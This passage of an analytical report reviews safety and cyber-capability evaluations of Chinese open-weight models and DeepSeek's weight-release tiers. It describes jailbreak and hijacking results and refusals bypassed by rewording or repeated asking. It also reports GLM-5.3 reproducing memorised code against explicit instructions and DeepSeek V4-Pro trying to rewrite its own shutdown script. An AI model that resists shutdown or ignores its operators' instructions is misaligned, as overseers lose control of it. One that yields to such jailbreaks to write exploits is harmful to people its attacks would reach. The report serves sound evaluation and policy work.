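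- With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the hijacking and jailbreaking figures show DeepSeek at its best.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and to study the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. In NIST's announcement, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the hijacking result should still matter to a company deciding whether to give DeepSeek's model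 access to its email. But a Chinese developer who read the announcement would be very unlikely to see CAISI as a neutral body it could safely give an unreleased model.

CAISI's next report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

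| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Science | GPQA | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |

"Modest" fairly describes most of the gains in the table, but Kimi gained 14 points on CVE-Bench. It gained nothing on Cybench, the other cyber benchmark. With only two cyber benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether Moonshot's model was better than DeepSeek's at hacking in general or just at one kind of task.

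CAISI also asked political questions in four languages. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of this censorship.

Censorship and propaganda in a model's answers matter to people who use it for news or research, but they are a different kind of problem from help with hacking or weapons. CAISI reports cover both, so a headline about a Chinese model's "risks" may refer to either.

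### GLM-5.2 and its mixed safeguards

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 more highly than CAISI did, placing its coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found that it was also well below the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai published no results on cyber skills, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's figures on those subjects cannot be compared with the developer's.

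The safeguard results were better than DeepSeek's had been, but uneven.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with a stated malicious purpose | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 tasks that involve building a working exploit | Never refused, in up to 300 turns per task |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but far more than American ones |
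| 31 publicly known hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks that software tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than closed American ones |

The first two rows seem to contradict each other. CAISI's explanation is that GLM-5.2 reacts to overtly malicious wording. It refuses a user who announces a plan to break into a company, but it complies when a user gives it a flawed program and asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Security researchers write exploits for legitimate reasons, so the second request isn't suspicious in itself, but a criminal can make the same request without mentioning a planned attack.

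Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers to the cyber and biology questions less detailed. CAISI measured detail as well as refusals because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless.

Comparisons with American models need some care because CAISI's safeguard tests used different setups. CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, including any filters the developer had added, but ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who downloads the model would. Z.ai's hosted service might have done better, but the downloaded version is the main concern with an open-weight model. CAISI tested that version only with its refusal training intact, not with its refusals removed, so the results are a lower limit on how easily people can misuse the model.

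UK AISI also met few refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro that summer. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly when asked to work out how a compiled program functions, but AISI's staff got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In one blind comparison, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building websites. Kimi K3 was an obvious candidate for a quick cyber test because it was so strong and anyone would be able to download it only eleven days after launch. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published their joint assessment on 23 July.

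They used two tests. The first was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that the Japanese institute later used too. Each of its 41 tasks is based on a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Software then checks for 16 signs of progress. Early ones include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Later ones include reading and writing the program's memory at will, then redirecting what the program does next. The highest is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code the attacker likes.

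The second test was "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the steps begin with scouting and attacks on websites, continue through stolen passwords and movement between machines, and end with data theft.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
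| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, of 10 attempts | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The American ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

On ExploitBench, K3's score is equivalent to about five of the 16 signs per task, compared with about 12 for the leading American models. K3 could often make some use of a flaw but never gained full control through one.

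The network result is more worrying. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack because it included a deliberate route to the goal, had no active defenders, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

One success in ten attempts also gives only a very rough estimate of the true success rate, with a standard 95% interval from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of completing the attack on at least one. The early failures might alert a real defender, which the simulation doesn't capture.

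Neither K3's safeguards nor any filters the host may have added stopped the model from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

### How far behind K3 really was

The institutes called the assessment preliminary and said K3's "hosting setup" had limited the number of tests, but didn't elaborate. They may have been unwilling to send private tests to servers they did not control, since CAISI had avoided outside APIs altogether for GLM-5.2. Because there were so few tests, CAISI's estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models.

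The choice of American models also makes a big difference. In its GLM-5.2 report, published six days earlier, CAISI gave these ExploitBench scores:

| Model | ExploitBench score, July GLM-5.2 report |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% |

K3's 32% is far below the 76% average of the leading models, but it looks close to the score of Opus 4.8, which Axios described as a frontier model of just weeks before. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21% in one and 24% in the other. The Japanese institute, using its own set-up, gave Opus 4.8 only 33%. Differences of a few points between testers are evidently normal, and they are small compared with the 44-point gap between K3 and the leading models' average.

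The American models also ran with their outer safeguards switched off. The public gets these models behind filters, which a criminal would have to defeat first, whereas K3's 17 steps were available to anyone. For a criminal without special access, the practical gap between K3 and the American models was therefore smaller than the table suggests, and K3 may even have been more useful.

A token limit may also have lowered K3's score. Each attempt at the network attack could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI has found that measured ability depends on such limits. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens can set a higher limit. The limit may have lowered the American models' scores too, but they had much less room to improve, since the best had already averaged 28.5 steps out of 32.

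The Decoder suggests that K3 may have done so much worse on cyber tasks than on general ones because it was trained on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of this. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little attack code. A model trained on those answers might then show the same gap as K3. But the gap could also come from a developer putting less effort into attack skills, or from the limits of the tests. It is also not typical of Chinese models, since CAISI placed GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier in cyber skills than overall.

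UK AISI had planned to repeat its usual cyber tests on K3 once the weights were released, which would have settled some of these questions. The two institutes updated their joint page on 12 August, but as of late October AISI's blog listed no separate assessment.

### When the reports arrive

K3 is the only one of these models on which the institutes reported before the weights were due.

| Model | Weights public | Report published | Report compared with weights |
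|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days later |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days later |
| Kimi K3 | Due 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 4 days earlier |

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published it nine days later. For K3, the two institutes needed seven days from the API launch. They were faster partly because the K3 assessment covers only cyber skills, while the GLM-5.2 report covers mathematics, science, software, hijacking and biology questions.

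Their four days also depended on Moonshot's schedule. If Moonshot had published the weights on the first day, as it did with K2 Thinking, the same report would have come out a week after the weights. R1 is the extreme case. People had been downloading it for about eight months before CAISI's first report appeared.

*Red Lines* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. That deadline would have fallen eight days before K3's weights were due, but it would still have been too late for GLM-5.2. Three days is also little time to find the kind of settings fault that misled the Japanese institute.

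Cooperation does not necessarily make the reports appear sooner. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the model was announced, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it reported on K3 about as quickly. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic was keeping that model from the public, the findings could still influence who got it. A bad result on K3, by contrast, would have left Moonshot four days to cancel a release it had already promised.

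Chinese developers now usually leave about two weeks between releasing a model through an API and releasing its weights. That is enough time for a narrow test like the one on K3, but not for a full assessment like the one on GLM-5.2. To finish a full assessment before the weights are released, an institute would need access to the model before the public, which only the developer can arrange.

### Has any Chinese developer cooperated?

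No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given UK AISI, CAISI or another foreign institute a model before its release. Moonshot's K3 is not a known exception, because its API was open to ordinary customers and the institutes have not said that Moonshot helped them.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua University, Nankai University and a group of Chinese security companies as Z.ai's partners in trials of GLM-5.3. It names no foreign institute. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by the rival developer Anthropic, notes that CAISI published its own assessment of the model on 17 September, about a month after the launch.

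The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no Chinese developer has shared a model for testing, because governments keep some testing arrangements secret even when the developers are friendly. In January 2026, the UK government was asked in Parliament whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say which models the government could test, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A Chinese company that shared a model with the UK government would have even stronger reasons to keep that secret.

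It is hard to tell whether a foreign report has ever led a Chinese developer to change a model. The most suggestive case is Moonshot. In July the two institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in October Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro after removing hacking material from its training data. Moonshot may have been responding to the report, but it may also have acted under pressure from Beijing or made the decision on its own, and it is not known to have credited the institutes. GLM-5.2's better resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking is weaker evidence, because CAISI's earlier criticism was of DeepSeek, a different company.

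## GLM-5.3: a delayed release of weights and what outside tests found

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Over the next nine weeks CAISI, Anthropic, the security firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all reported that the model had strong attack skills. Anthropic and Irregular also found that its safeguards did little to stop it from using them.

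### What Z.ai measured

GLM-5.3 has the same 753-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, in which developers train a base model further by rewarding it for solving tasks. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that as it scaled up post-training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

Z.ai's description of these skills as "emergent" is only partly right. The company deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model also became much better at turning flaws into working attacks, which Z.ai had not intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

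The model card gives scores on three cyber benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real software. ExploitBench is the 41-task test of browser exploits that CAISI and UK AISI had used on Kimi K3. ExploitGym is a larger set of exploit-building tasks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model in Z.ai's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
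| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks | 293 of 869 tasks |

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym, which news reports emphasized, rests on a lead of about 11 of 1,507 tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%. Their scores differed much more on the two exploit benchmarks. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on both but was still far behind the best American models.

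Z.ai also reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Axios attributed the discoveries to the company's GLM models in general, so earlier models may have contributed.

Counts like this depend on how carefully people check them. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), manual review reduced 759 crashes in the original CyberGym study to nine confirmed new vulnerabilities. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* describes Z.ai's count of 2,436 as verified, and verifying that many would have taken a lot of skilled work.

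### Who tested it before the weights came out

Z.ai's partners were Tsinghua and Nankai universities; the security firms Qi An Xin, Venustech, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak; and Xuanwu Lab, which belongs to Tencent, a rival developer. All are Chinese, and none is a regulator or a government safety institute. The only known government role came afterwards, when Z.ai submitted the flaws to two national vulnerability databases, CNVD and CNNVD.

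Z.ai's disclosure site already listed more than 2,400 flaws on launch day, so some partners had probably used GLM-5.3 or an earlier GLM model before then. If they had used GLM-5.3, this was cooperative testing before release, though only by evaluators the company had picked.

The published results of these trials show that the model is good at finding flaws in third-party operating systems and browsers. They don't cover whether it refuses a criminal's request, or how long its refusals would last once someone could fine-tune the weights.

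### What the two weeks changed

Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's coding tools and API before Z.ai released the weights. The company limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026) that Z.ai promised to finish a safety assessment and "harden" the model before publishing the weights.

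Z.ai described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The limits on sensitive functions also became mostly ineffective on the evening of 28 August, when anyone could download the whole model. Z.ai had acknowledged on launch day that it could not control how people used or modified the model after the weights were released.

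It is hard to tell what the hardening achieved, because the model card contains no results from the two-week safety evaluation. It does document the capability tests in detail, including software versions and time limits. Refusal rates from before and after the two weeks would have been enough to check whether the work made a difference.

GLM-5.2 came with the permissive MIT licence, but the licence for GLM-5.3 adds a restriction. An organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before it offers the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This affects large cloud companies, which are easy to identify and have reputations to protect, but it does not stop a criminal group from running the model on rented machines.

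The delay may not have covered the whole model family either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while the main model's weights were still due. This isn't necessarily a lapse, because Flash may be much weaker at hacking.

A two-week gap between launch and the release of weights was also fairly ordinary for a Chinese developer, but it was a change for Z.ai, which had published GLM-5.2's weights on launch day. The GLM-5.3 delay differed from other companies' delays because Z.ai publicly gave a safety reason for it and offered security firms special access.

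### The two government tests

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that the model trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

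Japan's institute followed on 30 October. Both used ExploitBench, which scores each task out of 16 points, so their averages can be compared with Z.ai's.

| Tester | Average score, of 16 | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | About 8.7 | Three, combined |
| CAISI | About 9.8 | Three, best one counted |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 8.34 | One |

CAISI's score is only slightly higher than Z.ai's, so Z.ai seems to have reported this dangerous skill honestly and, if anything, underestimated it a little. That counts in Z.ai's favour, because a developer that wanted to avoid trouble could have left the score out.

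The Japanese figure comes from the institute's second run, after it corrected the settings that spoiled the first. 日本時事新聞 breaks down the results by how far the model got. The test has five levels, and at the highest the model either controls which instruction the program executes next or can run arbitrary code.

| Result on 41 tasks | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at the highest level | 8 | 1 | 0 |
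| Tasks at one of the top three levels | 31 | 19 | 5 |

GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of its eight best results, which Kimi K3 had not done once in July. The scoring software ran each exploit to see what it did, so a convincing description of an attack would have earned no credit. Running all 41 tasks took 74 hours and cost about $679, or roughly $17 each. The comparison with Opus 4.8 may somewhat favor GLM-5.3, because the institute reran only the two GLM models with the corrected settings.

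These results do not show that GLM-5.3 can take over an up-to-date browser. The institute tested only V8, the browser's JavaScript engine, whereas a real browser also has a sandbox that confines an attacker who has gained control of one part. The flaws were also already public, so the model's training data may have included analyses of them or even finished exploits.

Such assessments go out of date quickly. On 2 October the same institute had reported that advanced exploit skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been publicly available to download for five weeks.

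### Anthropic's findings on safeguards

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and it has argued for restricting access to models with strong hacking skills. It benefits commercially from reporting that a competitor's open-weight model is dangerous, so its findings of 29 September need some support from other sources.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could be chance. CAISI's findings support this result. Its ExploitBench scores for the two models are also close, at 57% for Mythos Preview and about 61% for GLM-5.3. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview just over four months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which fits CAISI's estimate of the lag.

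Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards".

The comparison with Claude fairly measures what an attacker can obtain, but it is a less fair way to judge the two companies' training because a hosted Claude model can also have filters around it. Z.ai could still have trained its model to refuse more reliably.

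### Irregular's simulated attacks

Irregular's tests, published at the end of October, resemble a full attack more closely than the exploit tests do. The firm tested the officially released weights in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures.

GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 tasks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of the tasks. In the three successes, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built alternative connections through the network and coordinated work on several machines. Counting a task as completed after a single success is a generous standard, and it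 doesn't show how often the model succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, code remembered from training had helped the model. It could compare the altered program with the original it remembered, but this doesn't help find flaws that were already in the original. Closed models do this too. A high score on a test with planted flaws can therefore overstate how well a model would do on unfamiliar software.

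Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. This violation is small in a test, but it matters to a company that plans to give the model access to the company's own systems with instructions about what to leave alone.

### Where the four agree

All four testers found that GLM-5.3's attack skills were well beyond those of earlier open-weight models. Anthropic and Irregular, the two that reported on refusals in these tests, found that the model's safeguards offered little protection. Anthropic's conclusion is more credible because Irregular, which doesn't sell a competing model, reached the same one using different methods.

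Estimates of the lag vary. CAISI puts it at about four months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Irregular's results suggest an even longer lag. The firm first saw closed models make this kind of progress on its scenarios with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

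The results may differ partly because the tests measure different skills. A model can be close to the frontier at writing a single exploit but further behind at running a whole operation. UK AISI had found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which lagged further on a long network attack than on narrow tasks. This weakness offers less protection against skilled criminal groups, whose members can plan the operation themselves and use the model to write the exploits.

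### Whether defenders gain

Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders, arguing that an open world also needs "an open shield". Alongside the model, it launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, and offered scans to maintainers of open-source projects. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) noted that a free model that runs on a company's own machines makes it cheaper to look for weaknesses. Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can benefit.

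The best example involves the previous model, GLM-5.2. Hugging Face used it to investigate after OpenAI's models broke into its servers in July, because American frontier models had declined to help due to their guardrails. Investigating an attack often requires working with attack code, so filters can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker. An open model avoids this problem for investigators and attackers alike.

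But much of the benefit doesn't depend on publishing the weights. OpenVuln runs as a service, and Z.ai's partners reported the flaws they found before the public had the model. Participants in Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities without a public release. Defenders need the weights if they can't send private code to an outside server, or if a host would refuse their work or not approve them for access. These defenders would still have received the weights after a longer delay, which would have left more time to fix the flaws the partners had found.

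OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". There is little public sign of that so far. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and that he sees this as weakening the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but the weights had been out for less than six weeks by then, and a victim can rarely tell which model, if any, wrote the code used in an attack.

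### Staged release or a short pause

On a favourable reading, Z.ai noticed a dangerous skill, published the scores, gave security firms early access and held the weights back while it worked on safeguards. No law required these steps. The Concordia AI researcher saw this as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. The scores from CAISI and Japan's institute suggest that Z.ai's measurements were sound.

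A critical reading is that the release was never really in doubt. Z.ai announced the release date together with the delay, and it didn't say which results would make it wait longer or keep the weights private. It chose the partners, all of them domestic, and outsiders can't see what they concluded about the safeguards. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for that requirement.

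The later tests support the critics' view of the safeguards. Irregular tested the weights that Z.ai published after Z.ai's two weeks of work, and the model still refused nothing. Z.ai may have made improvements that these tests missed, but it hasn't published evidence of them. The delay looks better as a precedent, because a company that has once held back weights for safety reasons will find it harder to say that doing so is impractical.

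A foreign institute could also have tested GLM-5.3 during the interval, as CAISI and UK AISI had done with Kimi K3, but neither is known to have published anything on GLM-5.3 before its weights came out. If Z.ai had waited about three weeks longer, CAISI's findings could have arrived in time to inform its decision about releasing the weights.

Z.ai is not known to have replied publicly to Anthropic's criticism, and it did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's report. Its November framework with Concordia AI, which calls for a wider safety margin for open models, is the closest thing to an answer.

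## How DeepSeek and MiniMax decide what to release

On 3 December 2026, two leading Chinese developers announced limits on what they would let the public download. DeepSeek published a detailed policy for deciding when to release a model's weights, but has not yet publicly applied it to a launch. MiniMax published no general rules, but it launched its new flagship, M4, with weaker hacking skills than the version it had tested, and postponed releasing the weights until it had finished its safety evaluations.

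### What DeepSeek tests for

DeepSeek's 12-page document covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation includes large-scale persuasion and deception, and loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself on its own, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. The filing tests required by Chinese law cover very little of this.

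DeepSeek's evaluators have to answer three questions about each risk, according to the Chinese technology news report *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). Can the model do the dangerous thing? Does it tend to do it? Can the safeguards available in a particular release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level? 刘 uses deception to show why the first two questions differ, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. A lack of inclination is less reassuring for hacking, because a criminal who uses the model supplies the intention.

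The answer to the third question can differ between a hosted service and downloadable weights, so DeepSeek approves the two separately. It also tests models without the server's filters. 程 lists this test among the conditions for more capable models, but 刘 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe it as a requirement for every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to release.

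DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate V4-Pro-0813, its August update of V4 Pro, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. This is one test of one model, but it is relevant to the decision by Concordia and Z.ai to leave loss of control out of their open-weight framework, since a downloaded copy would lack those guardrails.

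### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, and uses the results to place it in one of three tiers. It does this separately for each risk, because a model with a mediocre overall score may still be unusually good at, say, biology.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
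|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without server filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

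DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. A safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that still work after release, which favours changes to the training data over filters.

DeepSeek's evaluators also record how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and what the release would add to existing risk, by itself and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company won't go ahead with that release. According to 凤凰网科技, it can then pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

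The policy relies on expert judgment and sets no numerical limits, so outsiders can't tell from a test score whether DeepSeek should have published a model. Relying on judgment may be unavoidable for a risk such as a biological attack, which no benchmark measures directly.

### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek judged cyber skills by ExploitBench alone, using the scores that Z.ai published in August 2026. In that comparison, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 with 54%, and the best closed model had 78%. A new DeepSeek model that scored 60% would be L2 for cyberattacks. Suppose it is also weaker than the best open models in the other three areas, which makes it L1 in each.

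DeepSeek could approve the hosted service separately and launch it first. It would have to delay releasing the weights, because it can't publish a model's biology capabilities without also publishing its hacking capabilities. DeepSeek would first analyse how close the model comes to the cyber red line, add safeguards and test the model without its server filters. It would also consider releasing the weights in stages, perhaps to security firms first. The ethics committee would then have to approve the release.

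Now suppose that, while the committee is still deliberating, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 65%. DeepSeek's model, at 60%, is now below the strongest open model and has dropped to L1. If DeepSeek updates its reference group, it can publish the weights without a red-line analysis or a committee vote. ChinaTechNews describes the reference as the strongest open model "available at the time", which suggests that DeepSeek would update it, though the company could still choose to finish the stricter review.

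The boundary between L2 and L3 can move too. A DeepSeek model that scored 80% would be L3 when compared with a closed model that scored 78%. If an American company then launched a closed model that scored 85%, the DeepSeek model would become L2 and no longer need a documented safety margin, even though no one had published new weights.

### A threshold set by other companies

The case for L1 is that a release adds little risk when an equally capable model is already public. A criminal who wants help with an exploit can download GLM-5.3 today, so withholding a weaker DeepSeek model wouldn't stop him. But it would deprive defenders who need a model on their own machines, which DeepSeek's policy treats as a downside. A relative threshold is also easier to apply, because evaluators can run two models on the same tests and compare the results, whereas nobody has agreed on what ExploitBench score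 is too dangerous.

This argument is weaker than it looks, partly because two models with the same score may solve different tasks. If each solves half the tasks and their successes are independent, someone who tries both will solve 75% of them. A new model can also be no more skilled than an existing one but much cheaper to run, so more people can afford to use it. DeepSeek's requirement to estimate cumulative risk could catch some of these cases, depending on how seriously its evaluators take it.

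A developer could also mistakenly put an L2 model in L1, and skip the extra checks, after a settings mistake like the one that misled Japan's AI Safety Institute about GLM-5.3. DeepSeek is less likely than an outsider to misconfigure its own model, but it could easily misconfigure a rival's, which would usually push DeepSeek's model into a higher tier.

The argument doesn't work for the boundary between L2 and L3. Filters and account bans can keep the public from getting exploits from a closed model that can write them, so publishing the weights of a slightly weaker model could add a lot of risk.

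An L1 release can't raise the L1 threshold, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than one already public. If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy, the threshold would rise only after someone had done a red-line analysis and approved a stronger model. But most developers have no such policy, so the least cautious company sets the limit for everyone. Irregular found that GLM-5.3, for example, refused none of the simulated attacks, yet its release means DeepSeek can now publish the weights of models with more hacking skill under its ordinary procedure.

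The stricter tiers may not affect DeepSeek's next flagship much. DeepSeek was well behind Moonshot on general benchmarks in November, and CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in September. A DeepSeek model could improve considerably and still be L1 in cyber.

### Who checks DeepSeek's decisions

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. China's 2023 trial rules on science and technology ethics review require such committees to have at least seven members, so the committee's size is little evidence of DeepSeek's caution.

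DeepSeek also requires the people who run safety evaluations to be independent of those who manage releases. This should help, since a product manager with a launch date has a reason to want low risk scores. Still, product staff sit on the committee that makes the final decision, and everyone on it except an invited expert works for the company. 刘 doubts whether developers will strictly follow rules like these when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

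DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each release of a general-purpose model. The card must confirm that the company applied the policy, name the risks it covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators) and give the reasons for the decision. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, it will do better than Chinese developers have so far, since SemiAnalysis found matching safety results for only 3.6% of their models. But DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, which is the part outsiders would most want to check.

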